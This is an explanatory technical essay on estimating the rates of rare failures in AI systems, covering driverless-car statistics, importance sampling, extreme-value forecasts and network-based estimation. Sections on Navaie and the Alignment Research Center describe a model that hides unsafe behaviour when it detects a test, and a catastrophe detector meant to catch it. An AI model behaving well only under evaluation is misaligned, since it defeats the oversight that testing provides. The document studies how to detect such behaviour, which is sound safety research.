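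Greater confidence has to come from something other than the test. Littlewood and Strigini show that a 1,000-hour test can justify believing that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours only if the engineer was already almost that confident before the test. A simple design or a manufacturer's good record can support some prior confidence. But even ten successes out of ten with a development method would justify only about 92% confidence that the next product will succeed, if the engineer again starts from ignorance. Expensive safety analyses may not justify much more. Strigini (2025) observes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that analyses presented as showing that accidents are improbable enough to authorise operation are often wrong.

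Debugging also removes common faults first. In data that Littlewood and Strigini cite from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can introduce a new fault, so engineers need a further period without failures before they can trust the repaired program.

Separately written programs do not necessarily fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini point out that if one program fails on an input, the input is probably difficult, so the other program is more likely to fail on it too. If a second model had the same error rates as Model A, and its errors were independent of A's within each kind of input, multiplying the two overall error rates would give an estimate that both fail on about one input in 10,000. On hazards, however, both would fail one time in four.

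### Miles without a driver

Self-driving cars illustrate the arithmetic well because crashes of different severity happen at very different rates. In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that their safety record matched or beat that of American drivers at the time.

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
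|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles without any such event to show a rate no higher than this | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to detect a rate 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The middle row uses the 3/n rule at 95% confidence. The last row allows for some failures and gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and 500 years to cover 11 billion.

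*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates of this kind rely on a bell-curve approximation, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection matters most for very safe cars. For cars with a death rate 80% below that of human drivers, the simplest version of Kalra and Paddock's formula gives a test of only 78 million miles, less than the 275 million needed even with no deaths. For a 20% improvement, the approximation is reasonable because the test would include dozens of deaths.

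The mileage is no longer hypothetical. By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, had recorded about 271 million miles in five areas without a person at the wheel. It publishes the percentage by which its crash rate is below a human benchmark, along with the number of crashes avoided. Those figures, with the injury total reported in Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, imply roughly these counts:

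| Severity | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,025 | 185 | 82% |
| An airbag deployed | 435 | 78 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

For injuries as a whole, chance cannot explain a difference this large. The main doubt is whether the benchmark is fair. Clubic notes that Waymo raises the human injury figures to account for crashes that drivers don't report to the police, but the reduction would still be above 70% without this adjustment. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile over about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. For crashes of all kinds, TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives rates of 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people.

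The combined figure doesn't show differences between places. According to Clubic, the IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than that of human drivers. This may be due to chance or a local weakness, and separate data for the city would be needed to determine which.

The evidence on serious injuries is also strong, even with only three crashes observed. The 95% range for the expected number is about 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction is between 85% and 99% if the benchmark is right. That is precise enough to show that Waymo does better than the benchmark, but not whether one year's cars are safer than the previous year's.

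Clubic reports that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to isolate fatal crashes. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. If Waymo's record had no deaths, almost exactly that distance would be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher. But the record includes at least one death. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit by another vehicle. Waymo was apparently not to blame, but its comparison counts crashes regardless of fault. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles, and with two to about 580 million. The national death rate also includes motorways and country roads, so a fair comparison would need a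 local benchmark.

Waymo's fleet drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, so within a year or two its record could be long enough to answer the simplest question about deaths, if few more occur. The record can't show how likely a single event is to kill many people. The fleet's cars, about 4,000 of them, run similar software and could all have the same fault, so their miles are not independent trials for that purpose.

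Better reporting would help as the service expands. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) quotes the IIHS's president, David Harkey, as warning that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. It also reports the complaint of Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, that aggregate safety figures can understate unusual cases. That is a fair criticism of the injury totals, which consist mostly of ordinary crashes.

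### When the inputs change

All these limits apply to the distribution that produced the test inputs. If the inputs in use are different, the failure rate may be different too. Suppose no input is more than W times as probable in use as in the test. Then

failure rate in use ≤ W × failure rate in the test

For example, if 3 million random test inputs produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate in the test is one in a million. If W is 10, the limit in use is ten in a million. If some inputs in use could never have appeared in the test, W is infinite and the test sets no limit, however many inputs it included.

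Testing within a stratum avoids only part of this problem. The 1% limit from 299 hazards still holds if hazards become ten times as common, as long as the mix of hazards stays the same. But if a hospital buys a new scanner that accounts for 5% of its hazards, and the model gets all of those wrong, the model's error rate on hazards could be almost 6%, even though the original test was sound.

Waymo's figures have the same limitation. The company says its comparison covers only surface streets, not motorways. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* adds that it practically never snows in the five areas and that the benchmark doesn't fully account for the time of day. The 95% reduction in serious crashes therefore doesn't show how the cars would cope with a motorway in a snowstorm. In May 2026, Waymo paused its motorway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars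 handled construction sites, although Tucson.com reports that federal data showed no incidents of that kind in Phoenix.

Littlewood and Strigini thought engineers did not know how to describe the "stress" of a software environment well enough to predict reliability in one environment from tests in another. They noted that the same operating system could be much more reliable at one site than at another. Paté-Cornell gives test data more weight the more closely the tested parts and their surroundings resemble the real ones. The system can also change. Waymo's mileage goes back to 2019, and the early miles are good evidence about today's cars only if later software has not introduced new faults.

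Navaie argues that no finite set of tests can fully establish the safety of a general-purpose AI system, because its possible inputs are effectively unlimited. The 3/n rule can still apply, because it needs a random sample of the inputs in use rather than every possible input. Such a sample is hard to get when users and their purposes keep changing. Navaie also warns that an advanced model may hide unsafe behaviour during an evaluation. If a model behaves well only when it detects signs of a test, the test leaves out the inputs that would make it fail, and even a billion clean results would put no upper bound on its failure rate in use.

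## Estimating failures too rare to observe

To show that a model fails on fewer than one hazard in a million, a developer needs to test it on 3 million hazards without a failure, and few developers can collect that many. The alternative is to infer the failure rate from something easier to observe. Importance sampling makes failures more common in the test, then adjusts the estimate to account for this. Extrapolation uses how close the model comes to failing on the test inputs. The newest and least proven approach uses the model's internal calculations and may not need an example of a failing input.

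### Importance sampling

Let p(x) be the probability of input x in use, and let f(x) be 1 if the model fails on x and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate is the average of f over inputs drawn from p. The developer instead draws inputs from a second distribution q, chosen so that failures turn up often, and multiplies each result by p(x)/q(x):

failure rate = Σ p(x) f(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × f(x) = E_q[(p(x)/q(x)) f(x)]

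If q makes an input a thousand times too common, a failure on that input therefore counts as a thousandth of a failure. The two q(x) terms cancel, so the estimate is unbiased for any q that gives some probability to every input on which the model can fail. The bandit learner that trained on inputs its developer guessed were dangerous used the same correction.

Suppose a developer tests Model A on 1,000 inputs, half of them hazards. Hazards are 50,000 times as common in this test as in use, so each error on a hazard counts as 1/50,000 of an error. Model A makes about 250 such errors, which gives the correct error rate of 5 in a million. An estimate made this way is typically off by about 5.5%. Random sampling would need about 67 million inputs to be as accurate.

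The saving depends on the choice of q. An ideal q would produce only failures, each in proportion to its probability in use. Every weight p(x)/q(x) would then equal the failure rate, and a single sample would give the exact answer. But nobody can calculate those weights without knowing the failure rate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) makes a similar point about language models. A perfect guide would score each unfinished answer by its chance of ending in failure, so its score before the first word would be the failure rate.

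A poor q can be worse than random sampling. The variance of one weighted result is

Σ p(x)² f(x) / q(x) − (failure rate)²

and the sum becomes enormous if q gives very little probability to failures that are fairly common in use. Suppose half of Model A's hazard errors come from one type of scanner and half from another, so each type causes 2.5 errors in a million inputs. The developer knows only about the first type. Her q produces an error from the first type half the time and one from the second type once in a billion inputs.

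In a test of 1,000 inputs, she has a one-in-a-million chance of seeing an error of the second type. She will almost certainly report a rate of about 2.5 in a million, half the true figure, with no sign in her results that it is too low. If an error of the second type did turn up, it would have a weight of 2,500, and her estimate of the failure rate would be about 2.5, which is impossible for a probability. The estimate is still unbiased, but that only means it would be correct on average over many tests, which doesn't help someone who runs only one.

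A common safeguard is to draw some of the samples from p. If a tenth come from p, no weight can exceed ten, which prevents the absurd estimate. But the second type's errors would still appear in only about one sample in 4 million, so the developer would keep missing them.

### Dangerous traffic on demand

Engineers who test driverless cars use importance sampling to avoid simulating millions of uneventful miles. An early example, *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, used an adaptive form of the method in a simulator.

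Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained the simulated traffic around a car to challenge it more often than real traffic would. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's test centre for such vehicles, the team removed the long stretches of data in which other road users behave as expected and kept the moments that demand action, such as another driver running a red light. Feng and colleagues report that this made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times more efficient without biasing the estimates. At that rate, the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a car with no fatal crashes would shrink to between 2,750 and 275,000 miles. The team also drove a real car on highway and urban test tracks, using augmented reality to add the simulated traffic.

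These estimates are unbiased only for the traffic in the simulator, which the team modelled on recorded driving. If real drivers sometimes do things that the recordings don't contain, p itself is wrong, and no choice of weights will correct it.

### Rare answers to the same request

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so it may answer the same request safely thousands of times and then give a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how often this happens in five models trained to refuse harmful requests. They gave the models 313 such requests from a standard benchmark and collected 10,000 random answers to each, plus one answer in which the model always chose its most likely next word. Another language model judged whether each answer was harmful.

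| Model | Requests with a harmful answer in the single attempt | Requests with at least one in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Repeated sampling also changed which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B until each request had about 1,000 attempts, and to more requests after that.

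Collecting 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues drew 1,000 answers per request from an altered version of each model that was more likely to answer harmfully, and reweighted them. A language model calculates a probability for every word it writes, so they could compute the weights exactly. An answer's weight is the product of a ratio for each word, the original model's probability divided by the altered model's, so the altered model must stay close to the original. If the original were 5% more likely than the altered version to choose each of 200 words, the answer would have a weight of about 17,000.

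The reweighted estimates generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary answers. Angell and colleagues estimate that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and say that 500 are enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. They found a similar advantage when they measured how often two models flattered users or invented facts in reply to innocent questions, and it was larger for the rarer fault.

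The check covers only requests that produced at least one harmful answer among the 10,000, yet some of the published estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion. Those estimates may be correct, but there are no observed failures to compare them with. The judge's mistakes also matter more as failures get rarer. If it wrongly labelled one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, and the true failure rate were one in a million, its false alarms would outnumber real failures by about 100 to one. The method also requires access to the model's internal parameters, which companies often keep secret.

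A precise estimate for one request may be a poor guide to the next. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. In one case, the most harmful of the 25 versions raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. A developer therefore needs to know how the probabilities vary across requests. Angell and colleagues used estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to predict the chance that at least one of n new requests would exceed a given level of risk. The prediction matched the other 70% well, but this was a mild test because that group was only 2.3 times as large as the first.

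Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimate rare events without an altered model. They generate many answers at once with the original model, pausing at intervals to shift computation towards the unfinished answers that, judging by the model's internal state, look most likely to end in the rare event. Each answer carries a weight, which methods of this kind divide whenever they copy an answer, so that promising answers aren't overcounted. The researchers report more efficient and reliable estimates than plain sampling gives, on both small and large models.

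### Forecasting from near-failures

All these methods produce many failures on purpose. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, warn that this may be dangerous, even during an evaluation, if the failures are severe. They prefer to build on a method from Jones and colleagues, which forecasts failures from a test that may contain none.

The method starts from a query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that one answer to that query shows the behaviour in question. A query with a probability of one in a million will look perfectly safe in an ordinary test, and so will a query with a probability of one in a trillion. But the first is much closer to causing a failure, and its probability still contains useful information. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score:

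ψ = −log(−log p)

A probability of one in a trillion gives a score of −3.3, one in a million gives −2.6, and one half gives 0.4. They chose this scale because of extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values follow one of three patterns. In the Gumbel pattern, which Jones and colleagues expect here, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises:

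log S(ψ) = aψ + b

S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, and the slope a is negative. The developer calculates a score for every query in the test and fits the line to the ten highest. To forecast the score that one query in n will exceed, she sets S to 1/n, which gives

ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a

and then converts the score back into a probability, exp(−exp(−ψ)).

Suppose the line fitted to a test of 1,000 queries rises by half a point for every tenfold increase in rarity:

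| How rare the query is | Score on the line | Chance that one answer fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −3.0 | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.5 | 5 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 | −2.0 | 6 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 1 in a million | −1.0 | 6.6% |

The test would almost certainly show no failures. But if the line continues, the worst query in a deployment of a million queries would fail about once in 15 attempts.

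### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 kinds of dangerous technical information. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save compute, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed answer, which a model can calculate without generating text.

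Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3,000. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also forecast too low a probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for their method. This difference is important for safety because low forecasts give false reassurance.

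The method can also forecast the chance that at least one answer shows the behaviour when each of n queries gets a single answer:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This can be high even if no single query is likely to cause a failure. In tests of 1,000 queries, estimates of it were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the simpler method.

The fixed answer is only a stand-in for the many ways a model could reveal the same information. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues estimated each probability by sampling 100 or 500 answers and checking them for a key word. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and they correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed one half in 75% of cases. They suggested using importance sampling to make such estimates with less computation, and Angell and colleagues later did so.

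The forecasts depend heavily on which ten queries score highest. Jones and colleagues also never extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would have cost too much. They argue that going further takes only a little more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale. The arithmetic is right, but the trend is more likely to depart from a straight line over a longer range, and a new kind of query may begin to appear within that range.

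### Three sources of error

Schwarzer and Niekum work out what can go wrong. They divide the forecast error, counted as positive when the forecast is too high, into

rank term + curvature term − occupancy term

plus a remainder that is small for some distributions of scores and not for others.

The rank term comes from chance. The method treats the highest score in a test of 1,000 queries as one that about 1 query in 1,000 would exceed, but the true figure might be 1 in 300 or 1 in 5,000. With ten scores and the usual way of assigning ranks, the forecast tends to be too high. Assigning ranks differently can remove the average error, but not the variation from one test to the next.

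The curvature term appears when the true relationship isn't a straight line. The forecast is too high if scores rise more slowly than the line as queries get rarer, and too low if they rise faster.

The occupancy term arises when the test lacks a rare kind of input that appears in use, and it always makes the forecast too low. In the running example, a test of 1,000 random inputs has only a 1% chance of containing a hazard, so its ten highest scores will almost certainly come from routine inputs. A million inputs in use would contain about ten hazards. The line fitted to the routine inputs could be perfectly straight and still give no information about those hazards. If a model's scores on common inputs carry little information about its scores on rare ones, as Schwarzer and Niekum point out, no forecasting method that uses only common inputs can solve this problem.

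They then tried the forecast on real users' prompts that had been marked as toxic, scoring each by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and the forecast was too low for every one. In one illustration, chosen because the error was large, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050 others, a set only about eight times as large. The forecast was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude).

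Jones and colleagues had found low forecasts in only about a third of cases. The most likely reason for the difference is that they generated all their queries about each subject from a single instruction, while real users write many different kinds of prompts. If so, the all-eleven result is a better guide to ordinary use, although it covers only one dataset and a fairly mild fault.

### Training a model to fail predictably

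Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model to make the forecast accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small test set and a large "deployment" set. They use the test set to forecast the highest scores in the deployment set, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's squared error.

A model could meet this objective by becoming more dangerous, since raising the test-set scores also corrects a forecast that is too low. This happened in one trial with a fixed split. The squared error on new inputs fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a failure rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5. To discourage this, the main method applies the correction from each input only if it would lower that input's risk.

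They tested the method on a game in which a language model must keep a password secret. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of the most effective attacks, which made up 0.32% of all prompts, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, so a typical error became nearly eight times smaller. Training the model only to keep the password reduced the squared error by a factor of less than six. Both kinds of training made leaks much rarer.

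The advantage was smaller in a second experiment, where a program had to move through a grid while avoiding traps. Forecast training reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, and ordinary training for a better score reduced it by a factor of 15. Correcting the forecasts with an adjustment fitted on the training data raised these factors to 52 and 26, respectively.

Another version of the method changes the model as little as possible. On the toxic prompts, it improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets and reduced the total squared error by a factor of 3.2. Earlier attempts on the same prompts had ruined the models' replies.

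The method could also have taught the password model to leak the password later in its reply, because training looked only at the first word. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from each of three 4-billion-parameter models. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them, and neither trained model leaked it. That is reassuring for this game, but the training sets contained the same kinds of attack as the final test. Training a model this way requires a large set of inputs that includes the rare, dangerous kind, so the method offers little protection against a hazard that nobody has thought of.

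### Estimating without finding a failure

For failures too rare to find by search, the Alignment Research Center wants to calculate the probability of a catastrophe from the structure of the network. In its example, an AI assistant suggests engineering plans, and a second program, the catastrophe detector, flags a plan only if 20 internal measurements are all too high. If a developer can find the feature of the network that drives each measurement, and each feature is independently active on one input in 100, the chance that all 20 are active together is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by testing.

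This calculation, like the one for the three safety valves, assumes independence. If one unusual kind of request activates all 20 features and makes up one input in a million, the true probability is at least one in a million.

The detector has to be a program, because the estimate treats the assistant and the detector as one large network. It must have a reasonable chance of recognising any catastrophe, and it must be possible to build a useful assistant that almost never sets it off. The Center's default plan is to use a weaker AI system that people trust, give it more time to think, and let it question the assistant and run experiments. It could also flag anything it doesn't understand.

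Like the catastrophe oracle, the detector might miss a disastrous plan from a more capable system. If it has no chance of recognising such plans, the estimated risk will be zero. The detector might also mistakenly flag harmless plans, and if these false alarms are more common than real catastrophes, we can't use the estimate to tell a safe assistant from a dangerous one.

The Center is especially interested in an assistant that behaves well whenever it suspects a test. Such an assistant would probably mistake a test for real use occasionally, though perhaps too rarely for testers to see. Its probability of causing a catastrophe on test inputs would still be far higher than that of an honest assistant, which would be very unlikely to cause an elaborate catastrophe by accident. Even a rough estimate of this probability could therefore distinguish the two. The method fails if the dangerous assistant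 misbehaves only on one particular input that the testers don't know about and can't produce.

### Following the probabilities through the network

A neural network processes an input in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers, called activations, into another. To estimate the probability of a rare catastrophe, a developer can approximate the distribution of the first layer's activations with a simple formula, such as a bell curve in many dimensions. The developer then calculates the closest formula of the same kind for each later layer in turn, and uses the formula for the output to estimate the probability.

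The Center considers this approach fundamentally flawed, for two reasons. The first is that it discards information about how the network computed each number. Suppose one layer calculates a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next layer calculates the same function again and checks that the two answers match. The answers always match, but if the function is too complicated for the formula to capture, the method treats them as two independent coin tosses and puts the chance of a match at 50%.

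The second problem is harder. Suppose a function with N possible inputs is equally likely to return 0 for all of them or 1 for exactly one, and nobody can work out which. A sensible estimate of the chance that a random input returns 1 is 1/(2N). A method that considers only activations that some real input could produce can't give this estimate, because it can report a probability above zero only if an input that returns 1 exists, and nobody can work out whether one does. If the method also allows impossible combinations of activations, a network that checks its own consistency can make the estimate meaningless. The Center hopes to avoid this by working with summary properties, such as averages and correlations, that need not belong to any actual distribution.

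Exact answers are infeasible in general, because a method that always gave them could also solve problems that computer scientists believe are intractable. The Center hopes only that an estimator with access to everything the training process used might be able to detect a dangerous network, since training is what would have made it dangerous.

### A contest on small models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared the two approaches on three small language models with one, two and four layers. The inputs were strings of random tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The task was to estimate the probability that the model would rank a particular token as the most likely to come next. For each of eight kinds of input, Wu and Hilton picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

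To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method could call the model only 65,536 (2¹⁶) times, too few to expect any target to appear even once.

Two of the methods were forms of importance sampling. One calculated how much each token in the input tended to favour the target, and made the tokens that favoured it more common in the samples. The other moved from one whole input to the next by changing a single token at a time, so it could also find combinations of tokens that jointly favoured the target.

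The other two methods extrapolated from activations. The better one recorded the model's activations just before it chose a token, split each record into two uncorrelated parts, and paired every first part with every second part. This turns n records into n² artificial ones, so 65,536 records could yield about 4.3 billion. The estimate was the share of artificial records that would make the model choose the target. The other method fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

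Both versions of importance sampling did better than the pairing method, which did better than the bell curve. The bell curve was barely better than giving the same answer every time. The simpler version of importance sampling did best on the smaller models, and the version that searched for combinations did best on the larger ones.

Wu and Hilton still think activation methods are worth pursuing, because importance sampling has to find failing inputs, which is sometimes infeasible. For example, if a model computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input, finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible. But the chance of getting that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. Training a model to lower an activation method's estimate might also be a new way to make failures rarer. Doing the same with importance sampling amounts to ordinary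 adversarial training on the failures it finds.

Real failures are also more complicated than the ones in this contest. A developer could easily block a single unwanted token, but a harmful plan may take hundreds of tokens, and real users don't choose each word independently of the others.

### A second look at the scores

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that Wu and Hilton's scoring relied on true probabilities, which a developer facing a real hazard wouldn't have. Importance sampling often failed to find any input that produced the rarest tokens, so it estimated their probability as zero, which the scoring formula can't handle. Wu and Hilton had therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens.

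The scoring formula also punished low estimates much more than high ones. For a true probability p and an estimate q, the penalty was

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

which is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. Parulekar and Liu replaced it with a family of formulas that can handle zeros and let the user choose how much worse a low estimate is than a high one. They then repeated the contest without adjusting the estimates.

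They also tested a new method that works on activations in stages. It starts with a population of typical activations, discards those furthest from producing the target, copies the rest with slight variations, then repeats the process with a stricter cutoff. If each of nine stages keeps a tenth of the population, the estimated probability of passing all nine is one in a billion. The method doesn't need to find an actual input that produces the target.

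When the scoring formula penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method beat all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with the pairing method on the two-layer model. When the formula penalized underestimates much more, the pairing method beat the new one. Parulekar and Liu explain that the pairing method usually overestimates, most of all for the rarest tokens, because its two parts are uncorrelated but not really independent. This bias helps its score when underestimates are penalized more. Someone deciding whether to release a dangerous system might accept that bias, but someone choosing which of many alarms to investigate probably wouldn't.

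The result weakens the case for importance sampling for the rarest tokens, at least within this budget and on these small models. It doesn't establish a dependable replacement, because the new method's errors vary more from token to token than the pairing method's, and some of its estimates are far too low. Parulekar and Liu trace these low estimates to the formula the method uses for typical activations, which gives the wrong frequency for extreme values. The true probabilities are also uncertain at the bottom of the range, where 4.3 billion inputs would produce a one-in-a-billion token only about four times.

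### Back to simpler networks

The Alignment Research Center has since turned to an easier problem, which *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes as understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling can. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this research, describes the conjecture behind it, the matching sampling principle. It holds that if random sampling can estimate a quantity, a method that uses the network's structure should be able to estimate it at least as well.

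The first strong result came in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is one of the simplest kinds of neural network. The paper's method runs no samples and is substantially more efficient than sampling, both in theory and in experiments. According to Parulekar and Liu, it can also outperform sampling on some low-probability events.

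But these networks are untrained, with random parameters. The Center warned in 2024 that treating a trained network as random would give a terrible estimate of its chance of catastrophe, because training makes a network far from random. Extending the method to trained networks is therefore the main obstacle to using it on a system like Model A, whose errors on hazards depend on what it learned.

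## Does a different training objective change behaviour on rare inputs?

Model A fails on half of all hazards because of what it learned in training, so one remedy is to change the training objective. The developer could give hazards more weight in the loss, minimise CVaR instead of the mean, or minimise the worst-stratum risk. Each choice changes which model is optimal, but training may still produce much the same model.

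### One hazard in 100 batches

At each step of training a neural network, the developer draws a batch of training examples and computes a gradient for each one, which shows how to adjust the network's parameters to lower the loss on that example. The developer then adjusts the parameters slightly, using the average of these gradients.

In the running example, about one in 100 batches of 1,000 random inputs contains a hazard. If the gradients on single inputs are all about the same size and point in unrelated directions, random noise shifts the batch average by about 3% of the size of one gradient. That is about 3,000 times the 0.001% that hazards contribute on average.

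Multiplying the loss on hazards by 100,000 doesn't solve this. It makes their average contribution as large as an ordinary gradient, but that contribution all comes from one batch in 100, where it is 100 times as large as an ordinary gradient. To keep these large updates from damaging the network, the developer has to take smaller training steps, which slows down the learning of everything else.

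Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, call this problem the curse of rarity. They consider training in which the gradients on routine inputs cancel out on average, so only rare events contribute to the average gradient. They prove that leaving out the routine inputs then reduces the variance of the gradient by a factor of at least 1/p, where p is the probability of the rare event, without introducing bias. For a hazard with a probability of one in 100,000, the variance falls by a factor of at least 100,000. An event ten times rarer makes the variance ten times larger, which they describe as exponential growth because they measure rarity by the number of zeros in p.

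The proof also assumes that gradients are about as large on routine inputs as on rare ones. Liu and Feng argue that this roughly holds at the start of training, when the parameters are random. But an untrained diagnostic model has almost everything to learn from routine inputs, so their gradients won't cancel out at first. Later in training they nearly do, but by then most of them are also small. Liu and Feng say that neither assumption has to hold exactly. Cancellation is plausible in their own application, where simulated traffic learns to challenge a driverless car and has nothing to learn from uneventful driving. For a diagnostic model, a factor of 100,000 is probably too high.

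The problem gets worse as a model becomes safer, because it makes fewer of the mistakes it could learn from. Liu and Feng also report that the usual methods for unbalanced data work for ratios of up to about 1,000 to one, while ratios in safety-critical perception for cars often exceed a million to one.

In an earlier version with the same title, Liu and Feng (2022) warn that the network needs near misses, in which the car avoided a crash, as well as crashes, because it has to compare what failed with what worked. Even within a recording of a crash, the minutes before anything went wrong may contain no useful information.

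### Where training starts

*Safe Start* describes another obstacle, which better gradients do not remove. Lam and Meesena (2026), in *Safe Start*, study objectives of the form

F(x) = f(x) + γ p(x)

where x is the decision, f(x) its average loss, p(x) its extreme risk, such as the probability of a catastrophe, and γ the weight on that risk. For the second term to matter without swamping the first, γ has to be roughly 1/p at the best solution. If the best solution causes a catastrophe once in 100,000 cases, γ is about 100,000.

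With a weight that large, the gradient is enormous at a risky solution but modest at a safe one. One of the paper's examples uses the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula to find the reserve t for a very small α, when losses follow a bell curve. Starting from a reserve of zero, a step size of 0.00001 moved the reserve slowly towards the answer, while a step size of 0.0001 overshot it and landed at about 5.4. On that side the gradient is never more than 1, so moving back one unit takes at least 10,000 steps. Larger step sizes overshot by much more.

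Lam and Meesena prove that some problems behave this way under any schedule of shrinking step sizes, even with exact gradients. Their remedy combines a safe start, meaning a starting solution whose risk is already about as low as the best one's, with importance sampling or a similar method for reducing noise in the gradient. The number of samples required then grows more slowly than any power of 1/p, whereas without either one it can grow as a power of 1/p. In one demonstration from a safe start, ordinary gradient descent needed batches 10,000 times larger to be as stable as the version with less noise.

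The theorems assume a convex objective, which neural networks don't have, and a simulator that can produce the rare event. The advice to start with a safe model and then relax it is still worth trying, because developers more often start with a model trained to minimise average risk and try to make it safer. For the filter that diverts suspected hazards to a person, this would mean starting with a filter that diverts nearly everything and training it to divert less.

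### Weights that wear off

Even if the developer overcomes these obstacles, the weights may have almost no effect once the network gets every training example right, as large networks often can. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks with weights that favoured one class over another by up to 256 to one in either direction. The weights made a clear difference early in training, but after enough passes through the data, the weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones for most of the ratios.

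The reason is easiest to see in the usual loss for classification. On an example that the network already gets right by a wide margin m, the loss is close to exp(−m). Giving the example a weight of w changes this to

w exp(−m) = exp(−(m − ln w))

so the weight has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln w. A weight of 256 is worth 5.5 units of margin, and a weight of 100,000 is worth 11.5. Once every example is on the correct side, training can reduce the loss further only by increasing the margins, and it can do that forever. A fixed handicap of 5.5 matters when margins are around 5, but much less when they are around 50.

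For example, suppose the filter gives an input at position x the score ax + b and diverts it if the score is positive. The training set has one hazard at x = 1, with a weight of 256, and one routine input at x = −1, with a weight of 1. For any given a, the loss is lowest when b is half of ln 256, or about 2.8. If a is 5, the filter diverts everything in the upper 78% of the gap between the two examples. If a is 50, it diverts the upper 53%. Without the weights, it would divert the upper half in both cases.

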